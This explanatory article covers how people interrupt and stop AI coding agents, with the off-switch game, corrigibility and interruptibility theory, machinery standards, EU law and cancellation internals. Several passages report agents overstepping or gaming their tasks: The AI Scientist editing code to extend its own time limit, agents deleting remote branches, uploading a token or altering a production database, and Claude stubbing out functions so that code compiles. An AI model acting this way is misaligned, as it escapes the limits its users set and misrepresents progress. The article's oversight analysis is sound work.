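# Emergency stop and interrupt controls for AI coding agents

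## Where a person can step in while a coding agent works

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do programming work. It opens and changes a project's files, runs commands and calls outside services for minutes or hours with little supervision, whereas a chatbot answers a request for code with text. The best-known agents include Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Copilot in the editor VS Code (GitHub and Microsoft), Replit's Agent and Devin (Cognition). Each lets its user halt or redirect the work with a key, a button or a typed message.

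Users need these controls because a coding agent chooses the steps of a task as well as carrying them out. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) distinguish delegating an action from delegating discretion, the judgement about what steps to take. Someone who asks an agent to repair a login page does not choose the commands it runs and may never look at most of them. A stop control lets the user take back that judgement partway through the task.

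### A failing test, step by step

Suppose a programmer's login code, in a file named auth.ts, no longer passes its automated tests, which check whether the code gives the expected results. She asks the agent to fix the failing tests. Anthropic's *Agent loop* traces this job step by step. The software around the model sends it her request. The model responds with a request to run the tests, and the software runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests the contents of auth.ts and the test file, and the software returns both. Next, the model requests a change to auth.ts and another test run, and this time all three tests pass. Finally, the model replies that it has fixed the bug. The work ends because that reply contains no further request.

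Each request of this kind is a tool call, and the cycle of request, execution and result is the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's agent in much the same way. On every pass, the model either produces its final response or requests a tool call. If it requests one, the program executes the call, adds the output to the text it sends the model, and queries the model again. Human intervention is possible because the model only produces text, and an ordinary program carries out actions such as deleting a file or starting a server. That program can wait, ask for approval or refuse before it acts.

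A turn is everything the agent does between a user message and the moment it stops. Bolin uses the word this way and notes that one turn may include hundreds of tool calls. But in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, each pass through the loop is a turn, so the repair of auth.ts takes four turns. A limit of two would end the job after the agent reads but before it edits.

A session is a series of turns that share a history. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code saves every message, tool call and result to a file on the user's machine, so the user can close the program and resume the session later. For a larger job, the main agent may start a subagent, which does part of the task, such as searching a big project for every use of one function, and returns a summary. The person then has several loops to supervise, and stopping one does not necessarily stop the others.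 A cloud agent runs its loop on a provider's servers, so users cannot stop it by shutting down their own machine and have to rely on the provider's controls.

### From the plan to the undo button

The programmer can intervene before the agent has changed anything. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. If the agent plans to rewrite the tests when the fault is in the login code, she can object with almost no work lost. She also sets the agent's permissions. In Manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs shell commands. In a looser mode, it edits files without asking but still asks before most other commands. Rules that forbid an action apply in every mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Passi and Singh call this kind of preparation "steering", but the makers of coding tools use that word for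 instructions the user sends while the agent works.

An approval prompt shows the action an agent proposes and waits for permission before the agent takes it. This is the best moment to refuse a dangerous command, because the command has not run yet. A refusal does not end the turn, however. Claude Code passes the refusal to the model as the result of the tool call, and the model typically tries another approach.

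The problem with approval prompts is that there are too many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives 97%. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands are probably harmless, so these figures do not prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, but they do show that a prompt seldom changes what happens. Many users auto-approve instead, so actions run without a prompt. Current versions of Claude Code start most interactive sessions in auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) reviews the actions. With fewer prompts, oversight depends more on what the person can do once work is under way.

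The least disruptive way to step in while the agent works is steering, which means sending a new instruction without ending the turn. GitHub's *Steering and queueing* describes it as a way to correct the agent's course without aborting. If a programmer sees the agent open the test file for editing, she can tell it not to change the tests. In Claude Code, the model receives her message after the running tool calls finish, so a slow command delays the correction. If she cannot wait, she can interrupt the turn or force the program to quit.

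In a check-in, the agent stops on its own to ask the user something. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for these stops in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, while 11% were requests for approval or confirmation before an action. Check-ins let the user stop watching the agent, provided it detects when there is something to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

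Once the agent's turn ends, the programmer reviews the result. VS Code can show her the agent's edits with a choice of Keep or Undo, according to Microsoft's *Use chat in VS Code*. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before the agent edits it, and pressing Esc twice lets her return to an earlier state. A saved state of files or conversation is called a checkpoint.

### Interrupt, forced stop and emergency stop

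An interrupt ends the current turn but keeps the session, so the user can resume work with new instructions. In Claude Code, pressing Esc cancels the running tool call, and the agent keeps the work done so far and waits. If the user typed more messages during the turn, Claude Code sends them as soon as the turn ends, and the agent continues without waiting.

A forced stop ends the agent's processes from outside, whatever state the work is in. A programmer might kill the process through the operating system when the agent no longer responds to Esc. She may then find a half-written file or a partly applied database change, with no final message from the agent about how far it got.

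An emergency stop is meant to halt all activity of an agent or group of agents at once. Coding tools rarely offer anything so broad. The nearest equivalent in *Interactive mode*, Anthropic's reference for Claude Code's keyboard commands, is Ctrl+X Ctrl+K. Pressing it twice within three seconds kills all background subagents in the session, but not agents in other sessions.

A button labelled "stop" may stop the model's response, the command now running, commands left running in the background, the subagents, or the whole session, and the label does not show which. VS Code offers both "Steer with Message" and "Stop and Send", which end the current response and put the user's new message in its place. "Steer with Message" lets the agent finish the active tool call first, while "Stop and Send" cancels the request outright, so the choice matters if the active call is deleting a folder. Replit's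 *Message Queue* describes a Stop control in the status bar that interrupts the active turn. An older edition describes a control named Pause that likewise stopped the agent's work loop.

Background commands can keep running after the turn that started them ends. According to a later edition of Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, Claude Code can answer new prompts while these commands run, and it stops them when the user exits. If the user moves the session to the background instead, the commands continue.

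### What a stop is for

People stop a coding agent for two quite different reasons. Either the work is going nowhere, or the agent is about to do damage.

In the first case, the agent is unproductive. The three tests might be failing because a database is not running, while the agent, unaware of this, keeps editing auth.ts. Or it might solve the wrong problem and make the tests pass by weakening them. Meanwhile it uses tokens, the units of text by which providers meter use of a model, and makes changes that somebody will have to read. Microsoft's *Get an agent back on track* recommends steering as long as the agent's approach is wrong but safe. If the same error keeps coming back, it advises the user to halt the retries and have the agent report the first error and the evidence behind its diagnosis before trying again. The losses from delay grow gradually, so a programmer who steps in five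 minutes late has lost roughly five minutes and some money.

Harmful actions include deleting data, deploying unfinished code to a live service and disclosing secrets. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such episodes. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of a project's history), and the agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. In others, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster or attempted to change the structure of a production database, which serves real users. Anthropic attributes these episodes to overeagerness, meaning that the agent pursued the user's goal but went beyond what the user had allowed. Such actions are hard to catch by watching because they look like ordinary progress until the last step, and a stop must arrive before the command finishes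 to prevent the harm. Microsoft tells users who see such an action coming to stop the request first and investigate afterwards.

A slow run can lead an agent to tamper with a control. Passi and Singh retell an episode from the testing of The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When some of its experiments ran past the testers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of shortening the experiments. This was possible because the limit was in code that the system could edit.

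### Four conditions for a useful stop

Whether a stop control protects its user depends on four conditions:

1. The person notices the trouble in time.
2. The person can reach the control.
3. The control halts the work.
4. The person can undo what the agent has already done.

It is hard to notice when an agent goes wrong if most of its work needs no attention. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes at their peak that January, and few people watch a terminal for that long. VS Code can notify a user in another window when a response arrives or the agent needs input, but neither notification helps while the agent is busy doing the wrong thing. Passi and Singh argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people grow complacent after a long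 run of success.

A user may fail to stop an agent for a reason as trivial as pressing the wrong key. According to Cognition's *Keyboard shortcuts*, Esc interrupts a working agent in Devin's command-line version, but in the panel that lists subagents it only closes the panel. To cancel a subagent there, the user has to select it and press x. Even when a user does cancel a command on their own machine, that does not recall a request that a remote server has already accepted.

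File edits are the easiest changes to undo. Checkpoints in Claude Code and VS Code do not cover changes to databases, deployments or other outside services. The Undo control in VS Code covers edits made through the agent's editing tools, but not changes that a terminal command made to the same files. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible in a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. The figure is rough because Claude made the classifications and Anthropic could not see the customers' downstream safeguards. The share of jobs with an irreversible step may be much larger than the share of calls, since one turn can include hundreds of calls.

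Passi and Singh list four requirements for effective oversight: adequate knowledge of the system, sufficient observation of what it does, meaningful control over it, and timely intervention when it fails. A person needs the first two to notice trouble, and Passi and Singh object to pause buttons because they are no use to someone who cannot tell when to press them. They do not list reversal separately. Their evidence comes from fieldwork that included a computational biology laboratory, where the team ran agents on benchmark tasks and examined the outputs and logs afterwards, so it bears more directly on review than on stopping an agent mid-task.

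One condition can partly make up for another. If the programmer can restore auth.ts with a few key presses, it matters little that she looked up ten minutes late. But if the agent has a password to the production database, a late stop may prevent none of the damage. An approval prompt before the command would then protect her better than any stop button, provided she reads it carefully.

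## The arguments for a human override and what they assume

An approval prompt protects a programmer only if she can tell a harmful command from a harmless one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes a formal argument for letting people switch machines off, and that ability is central to it. The game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but does not know how much a certain action is worth to her. It can act immediately without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to permit it or switch the robot off.

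### What waiting for a person is worth

Suppose a coding agent is considering a database clean-up that has a 0.7 probability of being worth +10 to the programmer and a 0.3 probability of destroying records she needs, which is worth −20. If the agent acts alone, the average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and if it switches itself off, the result is 0. An agent with only those two options would act, despite the 30% chance of destroying the records.

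If the agent waits and the programmer permits every good clean-up and blocks every bad one, the average rises to 7. If she blocks only a share b of the bad ones, her catch rate, the average is 7 − 6(1 − b), or 1 + 6b. A catch rate of one half gives 4, and a catch rate of 0.9 gives 6.4. At b = 0 she approves everything, and the average is 1, the same as without her. The override therefore raises the average by 6b.

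Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person decides rationally, waiting for her decision is never worse than acting or switching off, and is better whenever the robot believes the action could turn out either way. The proof parallels a theorem of decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice. If she presses the switch, the robot learns that the action would have been bad for her. Since the robot's goal is her benefit, it has no reason to disable the switch.

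Real people also refuse good actions. If the programmer refuses a share f of the good clean-ups, the average becomes 1 + 6b − 7f. If she refuses at random, b equals f, and the agent would do better without her. But she does not have to be very accurate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs less often when more is at stake. She lets an action of value U through with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β = 10, she permits 73% of the good clean-ups and 12% of the bad ones, for an average of 4.4. The agent stops benefiting from waiting only when β reaches about 95, at which point she permits 53% of the good ones and 45% of the bad.

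A human override adds less when bad actions are rare, as they probably are in most coding work. If the chance of harm falls to 1 in 100 and the payoffs stay the same, acting alone yields 9.7 on average, and a person who catches every bad action adds only 0.2. If she also refuses one good action in fifty, she adds almost nothing. But if the loss from a bad outcome rises from 20 to 2,000, acting alone loses 10.1 on average, and the agent is worth running only if the person catches more than about half of the bad actions. Supervised autonomy does need a reliable override in this case, because without one it is better not to run the agent.

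### What the game takes for granted

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this assumption explicit by recasting the game as one of incomplete information, in which chance determines the action's value and only the person learns it. A programmer who reads a shell command may not know which database it will reach, and the agent may have read more of the configuration than she has. Her decision then carries less information than the theorem assumes.

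Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also discuss the opposite extreme, in which a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it should do and the child does not. Their formula for the trade-off assumes that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to wait for the person's decision is then σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C), where E[π′] measures how steeply the person's permission rises with the value of the action, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty and the person's discernment, so a confident robot with an erratic overseer has reason to bypass her.

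Designers cannot simply make every robot very uncertain, because a robot that is unsure of everything is of little use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, more uncertainty than the evidence warrants lowers the value the robot produces, and the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. This matters for coding agents, which can choose among an enormous number of commands.

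*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) challenges the argument by considering errors made when the agent is designed. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework to which the game belongs.) A machine that learns what people value has a reason to obey a shutdown instruction as long as it can learn from the instruction which actions are valuable. Carey constructs scenarios in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes that reason. In the clean-up example, the error might make the agent certain that the clean-up is worth +10. The agent could then learn nothing from the programmer's refusals and would treat them as mistakes to avoid.

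The game also has only one decision, and the person's response is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

These arguments apply only partly to a coding agent built on a language model. The theorem about incentives assumes a machine that maximises the person's benefit under explicit uncertainty, and nobody has written such an objective into a language model. The arithmetic of 1 + 6b − 7f requires no assumption about the agent's motives. It holds wherever ordinary software makes the agent wait for an answer, as an approval prompt does. The arithmetic would have to change for a stop button, because the agent has already started to act by the time the user interrupts it.

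### An agent with a reason to resist

A year before the off-switch game, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied the same switch without assuming that the machine wants what is best for the person. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. Their shutdown problem asks for a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes and that the agent tries to maximise, with five properties:

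1. It rewards shutting down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to cause the press.
4. It rewards building further agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects, it has the agent pursue its normal task.

The obvious design rewards the agent for normal work when nobody presses the button and gives it a fixed reward for shutting down when somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent has a reason to prevent the press if the shutdown reward is too low, and to cause it if the reward is too high. A hypothetical case shows both effects. Normal work is worth 10, and the chance of a press is one half. The agent can give up 1 unit of reward either to conceal its faults, which lowers the chance of a press to 0.1, or to misbehave on purpose, which raises it to 0.9.

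| Reward for shutting down | Average if it works normally | Average if it conceals faults | Average if it provokes a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent works normally only in the middle row, where shutting down has exactly the same utility as the best normal work. Soares and colleagues propose this setting for the simple case, and it makes the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. But an indifferent agent has no reason to repair the button when it breaks, and they count such repairs as part of corrigibility. They knew of no utility function with all five properties.

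They also did not expect uncertainty about goals to solve the problem. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but unsure what produces it, would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) takes the opposite approach and proposes agents whose goal is to be shut down. The natural objection is that such an agent might manipulate people into pressing the button, which would violate the third property. The paper argues that designers can overcome this objection.

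For present coding agents, the most useful point Soares and colleagues make in *Corrigibility* is that programmers can easily make simple agents stop at the press of a button, but trouble begins when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, manipulating the people in charge or building agents without a button. In a coding tool, the model can't control whether the software around it obeys the Esc key. But an agent with a shell can edit configuration files and start processes that outlive it, so it may have the means to defeat a stop even without a motive. The AI Scientist, for example, tried to extend its own time limit. This required no wish to survive, since the system was trying to finish its experiments and had access to the limit.

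The theorems do not predict that a language model will resist being stopped, because its training does not give it a written utility function of this kind. But they do give designers reason to check that the agent cannot edit the controls and that a stop reaches every subagent, as the fourth property requires.

### What a learning agent makes of an interruption

An interruption can also change what an agent learns. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually comes to prefer the actions that earn more reward. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that such a learner receives less reward when someone ends a trial early. The learner may therefore learn to avoid situations where people interrupt it, even if the designer wanted it to enter them.

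Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong gave the standard treatment of safe interruptibility in 2016, and *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their definition. While someone holds the button down, a substitute policy (for example, "do nothing") takes over the agent's actions with a probability that starts below 1 and rises towards 1. The lower probability at the start lets the agent gather experience, and the rise means it eventually responds to the button. The agent is safely interruptible if the policy it would follow without interruptions still approaches the best policy for the original task.

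How a learner updates its estimates determines whether it passes. A hypothetical agent can work in a test copy for a reward of 6 or open the live settings. Once the settings are open, finishing the edit brings 10 and doing nothing brings 0. A supervisor interrupts half of the edits by forcing the agent to do nothing.

- Q-learning, a common method, values a step by the best action available afterwards. The best action after opening the settings is still to finish the edit, so opening them keeps a value of 10.
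- Sarsa, a close relative, values a step by the action that actually follows. Half the time this is the forced inaction, so the value of opening the settings sinks to 5.

The Sarsa agent comes to prefer the test copy, which has a value of 6, over the live settings, which have a value of 5. The interruptions have changed what it learned about the task. The Q-learning agent still prefers the live settings. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility* confirms that Q-learning is safely interruptible, provided the agent keeps exploring enough.

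*Enter the Matrix* discusses other remedies, such as switching learning off whenever someone presses the button. The paper itself proposes making an interrupted agent falsely believe that it is still acting on the world and collecting reward.

A safely interruptible agent does not learn from being stopped, even when it was stopped for doing something wrong. The Q-learning agent in the example will open the live settings again as soon as the supervisor stops watching. In the off-switch game, however, a press of the switch is evidence that the action was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the two results as complementary, because theirs concerns whether an agent will permit a stop and Orseau and Armstrong's concerns whether a stop disturbs its learning. A designer still has to decide which stops the agent should learn from.

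A coding agent does not normally retrain its model when the user presses Esc. The interruption becomes part of the conversation, and the model takes it into account as it would any other text. The Q-learning result therefore has little relevance within a session, but it becomes relevant if a provider trains a later model on records of interrupted work. If the training scores every interrupted session as a failure, the model could learn either to do better work or to look less alarming, and the provider could not tell which from the score alone.

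### How many commands land before a stop

None of these models accounts for the person's reaction time. In the off-switch game, the robot waits as long as she needs to decide, but a running agent keeps acting until she intervenes.

An example with invented but plausible figures shows how many commands an agent can run between going wrong and being stopped. The agent runs one command every 4 seconds. Its user checks the screen once a minute, so on average she looks 30 seconds after the agent goes wrong. She needs 5 seconds to understand the problem and press the key, and the software needs 1 second to halt the agent. In those 36 seconds, the agent runs about 9 commands. If it had gone wrong just after she looked away, the delay would be 66 seconds and the agent would run 16 or 17 commands.

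In this example, a faster stop mechanism would barely help her, because most of the delay comes before she knows that anything is wrong. If the software halted the agent instantly, the delay would fall from 36 seconds to 35. If she looked every 10 seconds, it would fall to 11 seconds, or about 3 commands. An alert that caught her attention at the first wrong command would cut it to 6 seconds, or one or two commands.

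The benefit of stopping an agent after 9 commands depends on how the harm is spread across the run. Suppose the agent is stuck in a useless cycle of edits and tests that would last 50 commands. A stop after 9 prevents the other 41, or 82% of the waste. If instead the first command drops a database table with no backup, a stop after 9 prevents none of the harm. Even a user who never looked away would be too late, because she needs 6 seconds to interrupt and the command may finish in less than one second. An interrupt can limit the harm from an irreversible first command only if that command is slow. For example, interrupting the deletion of a very large folder would save part of the folder.

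In the terms of the off-switch game, a stop button's catch rate is the share of bad actions that the user notices and stops before the harm is complete. For an irreversible command that finishes in under a second, that rate is close to zero however good her judgement is. If the software makes the agent wait for approval, a slow response does no harm and the rate depends only on her judgement.

### One engineer and 64 agents

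The delay grows when one person watches several agents. If the user checks each agent for 10 seconds before moving to the next, a round of 64 agents takes 640 seconds. An agent that goes wrong then runs for 320 seconds on average before she checks it again. If she takes another 6 seconds to react and halt it, the agent runs about 81 commands instead of 9. If the fault is in an instruction that all the agents share, she will see it in the first agent she checks. But if she takes 36 seconds to look, react and halt them all, the group runs 576 commands in that time.

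The number 64 comes from *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), which describes how Sumner used Claude Code to translate Bun, his toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. He ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days in May 2026. In a typical workflow, one copy of Claude wrote code, at least two others searched it for faults, and another applied the corrections. The workflows handled different stages of the translation, and 64 copies worked at once in the stage that fixed errors reported by the Rust compiler.

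The agents worked too fast for anyone to approve each action. In the busiest hour they made 695 commits, about one every 5 seconds, and at their peak they wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute. Sumner instead read the workflows' outputs for signs of trouble. When he found any, he had Claude change the loop's instructions rather than fixing the code by hand.

Sumner's first attempt to run the translation on all 1,448 Zig files went wrong in about two minutes because the agents were interfering with one another's work in a shared folder. One agent ran git stash, which sets uncommitted changes aside, another ran the command that restores them, and then one ran a git reset that discards such changes. Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid these commands and resumed the run. Claude also replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins when asked to get every part of the program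 to compile. Sumner changed one prompt, and the behaviour stopped a few hours later.

Some of Bun's tests start around 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk, and Sumner said they needed stronger isolation than a polite request. Instead of relying on instructions, he used an operating system feature to cap their memory and processor time. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

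Sumner's account shows that one engineer can direct dozens of agents by correcting the process that produces the code, at least under favourable conditions. He had a test suite with a million checks, and the agents worked on a separate branch, where ruining a file wasted time but did little other harm. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he is describing a project that succeeded. His method would not have protected a live database from the reset command, because he stepped in after the agents had run it.

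### Emergency stops on machines

Factory engineers have dealt with slow human reactions for much longer than developers of coding agents have. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, treats the stop as an addition to guards and other protective measures, not a substitute for them. A press with a stop button still needs a barrier that keeps hands out, because the blade may come down before anyone can reach the button. Similarly, an agent's first command may do irreversible damage before anyone can interrupt it.

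A second standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines three categories of stop. These categories apply to coding tools only by analogy, since a program has no motor to disconnect.

| Stop category | What the machine does | Nearest counterpart in a coding tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the moving parts at once | A forced stop that kills the agent's processes |
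| 1 | Brings the parts to rest under control, then cuts the power | Letting the active command finish, then closing the agent |
| 2 | Brings the parts to rest under control and leaves the power on | An interrupt that ends the turn and keeps the session |

ISO 13850 accepts only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. A coding agent's Esc key leaves the agent ready to continue, so under the standard it is an ordinary operating control. The standard also requires that an emergency stop work at all times and take priority over other functions, and that releasing the button never restart the machine by itself. Claude Code automatically sends waiting messages after an interrupt, which is convenient for redirecting work but unsuitable for an emergency.

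The analogy between stopping a machine and stopping a coding agent is weakest when the danger lies outside the thing being stopped. A saw that loses power coasts to rest and cuts nothing more, but a remote server may still carry out a coding agent's last request after the agent is forced to stop.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires a stop control for "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. According to the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers step in or interrupt them through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The procedure must bring the system to "a halt in a safe state". That requirement is closer to a category 1 stop than to cutting the power, and a forced stop in the middle of a database change might not satisfy it.

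Besides the stop button, the article requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on its output, and disregard or reverse that output. It sets no maximum time for a halt. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and the provider may build them in or specify them for the organisation that uses the system.

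These duties do not apply yet. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes a transitional rule that applies the Act to a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

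An ordinary coding assistant probably falls outside Article 14, because software development is not among the high-risk areas in Annex III. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists areas that include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and justice. A coding tool does not become high-risk just because its mistakes could be expensive.

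The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. A sentence excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes them. A company that turns a general coding agent into a tool for screening job applicants could also take on the provider's duties, because it has changed the intended purpose.

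The draft guidelines also cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. On this reading, an agent's treatment depends on the job it does, so one that both writes and operates the software for a credit decision would be harder to exempt than one that only suggests code. The draft dates from May 2026, and the guidelines will not be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements. Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, already has a guideline on human oversight under Article 14, but it is written for high-risk systems and not for agents as such.

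### The case for limits set beforehand

*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, quotes a specialist who complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". On this view, people stop worrying about a system once somebody is watching it, even though that person may judge its decisions poorly and may not be able to see how it reached them. Article 14 itself warns of over-reliance, but a warning does not make anyone more attentive during a long run.

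Stops also block useful work, so a nervous supervisor can do worse than a relaxed one. In the first clean-up example, the average was 1 + 6b − 7f. A programmer who refuses everything unfamiliar might block 90% of the bad clean-ups and 60% of the good ones, for an average of 2.2. If the programmer refused only the plainly dangerous ones, that might block 60% of the bad and 5% of the good, and the average would rise to 4.25 even though more mistakes got through.

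A rule that blocked the same 60% and 5% would also average 4.25, without needing attention or causing delay. It would work equally well on the first command and the ninth, and for one agent or 64. This is the strongest argument against relying on a stop button. If someone can describe the dangerous action in advance, it is safer to set a permission rule, withhold a password from the agent or cap its resources than to rely on a person to press Esc.

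It is hard to specify in advance what an agent must not do. A rule against deleting branches on a remote server would have prevented the deletion in Anthropic's log, but it would also block users who want the agent to delete branches. Sumner forbade git stash only after the agents had used it, and although he had capped memory and processor time, Bun's tests crashed the machine by filling the disk. Limits written as instructions work only if the model follows them, and an agent may be able to edit limits stored in its own working files.

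A rule and a human check can be used together. Suppose the rule blocks 60% of the bad clean-ups and the programmer catches half of the rest, without refusing any more good ones. Together they stop 80%, and the average rises from 4.25 to 5.45. She adds less than she would without the rule, and the bad clean-ups she catches are ones the rule's author did not foresee. She is likely to need more than 5 seconds to recognise those.

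## What happens inside the software when a user presses stop

In the example where an agent ran nine commands before its user could stop it, the software took one second to act on the key press. In that time it has to cut off the model's reply, end the running command, correct the record of the conversation and prepare for a new message. If one of these steps fails, the screen may show that the agent has stopped even though its command is still running.

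### From the key press to the running command

When a programmer presses Esc while the agent is running tests, the terminal program reads the key as an ordinary character and has to translate it into a cancellation signal, a flag or message that other parts of the program can check. In Gemini CLI, Google's open-source terminal agent, cancelling a tool call can make the pending request fail with an error named AbortError, which users used to see as a raw error listing. *fix(core): handle AbortError when ESC cancels tool execution* (PrasannaPal21, 2026) made the program treat this error as a normal cancellation, so it now shows "Request cancelled" and returns to the prompt.

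If the model is still writing when the user presses stop, the program around the model, called the harness, closes the connection that delivers the text. The reply may break off in the middle of a tool call, and the harness must not run the incomplete call. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists this among the ways a turn can end badly. Joshi based the paper's catalogue of design decisions on building one harness and testing ten others by hand.

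A single reply from the model can request several commands. If the program checks for a cancellation only once per pass through the agent loop, the second and third commands may start after the user has pressed Esc. According to Joshi, checking before every tool call and every request to the model prevents this. The stop should also withdraw any approval prompt still on the screen, because a late click on "Allow" could otherwise run the action.

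A tool call that is already running is harder to stop. Many programs rely on cooperative cancellation, in which the running code must respond to a stop signal by ending itself. AgentScope, an open-source framework for building agents, does this with an error that Python raises inside the agent's task at a point where the code is waiting for something, such as a reply from a server. *Airlock* (2026), a paper that compares agent frameworks, reports that the OpenAI Agents SDK cancels asynchronous tools the next time they wait, but does not stop synchronous ones.

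In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested cancellation in six open-source frameworks. Each test ran a small program without a model and cancelled it while its tool was working. The tool recorded exactly when it took effect. In all five Python frameworks, a tool on a separate worker thread completed its effect after the framework had reported the cancellation. Asynchronous tools stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tried them. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, asynchronous tools also kept running, because JavaScript cannot interrupt a promise, the object that stands for a pending result. The tests show that the fault exists, but they covered general toolkits and did not measure how often it affects coding agents.

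Approval prompts have a similar gap. A model can request two actions in one reply, and in the five frameworks that ask for approval before an action, pausing one action did not stop the other from running. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to see which actions ran during the pause. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran, while none of the 694 that came later or depended on the approval did. So when a programmer refuses a deployment because the whole plan is wrong, another part of the plan may already have run.

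### Asking a process to end, and forcing it

The test command runs as a separate process under the operating system's control. On Linux and macOS, the agent can end it with one of three signals:

- SIGINT is the signal a terminal normally sends when the user presses Ctrl+C. A program can catch it, tidy up and exit, or ignore it.
- SIGTERM asks a program to terminate. A program can catch or ignore this too.
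- SIGKILL makes the operating system end the process at once. The program cannot catch it and has no chance to tidy up.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, used to send SIGKILL immediately. Sauer (2026) explains in *fix(process): graceful process tree termination with SIGTERM before SIGKILL* that this kept commands from saving buffered data, closing network connections, ending their own child processes and removing temporary files. Sauer's change sends SIGTERM first, waits three seconds by default, and sends SIGKILL only if the process is still alive. This gives commands time to clean up, but stopping can take longer, and a harmful command that ignores SIGTERM can run for three more seconds.

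A signal to one process does not automatically reach the processes it started. The agent may start a shell, which starts a test runner, which starts a database. If the agent kills only the shell, the test runner and the database can become orphans, processes that outlive their parent. Unix systems let a program put related processes in a process group and signal them together. For example, the command `kill -- -14588` sends SIGTERM to every process in group 14588, according to Hitachi's *kill command (sends a signal)*.

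Ctrl+C sends a signal to a whole process group, which can include both the agent and its tools. Mertz explains in a change to a program named JP that this killed running tools before the program could end them in an orderly way. The change puts each tool in its own group, so the terminal's signal no longer reaches it, and has the program kill the tool when the user cancels. A program that stops its own tools can miss some of their processes. Overstreet's *KillOnDrop* fixed one that ended its internal task on an abort but left the task's child processes running.

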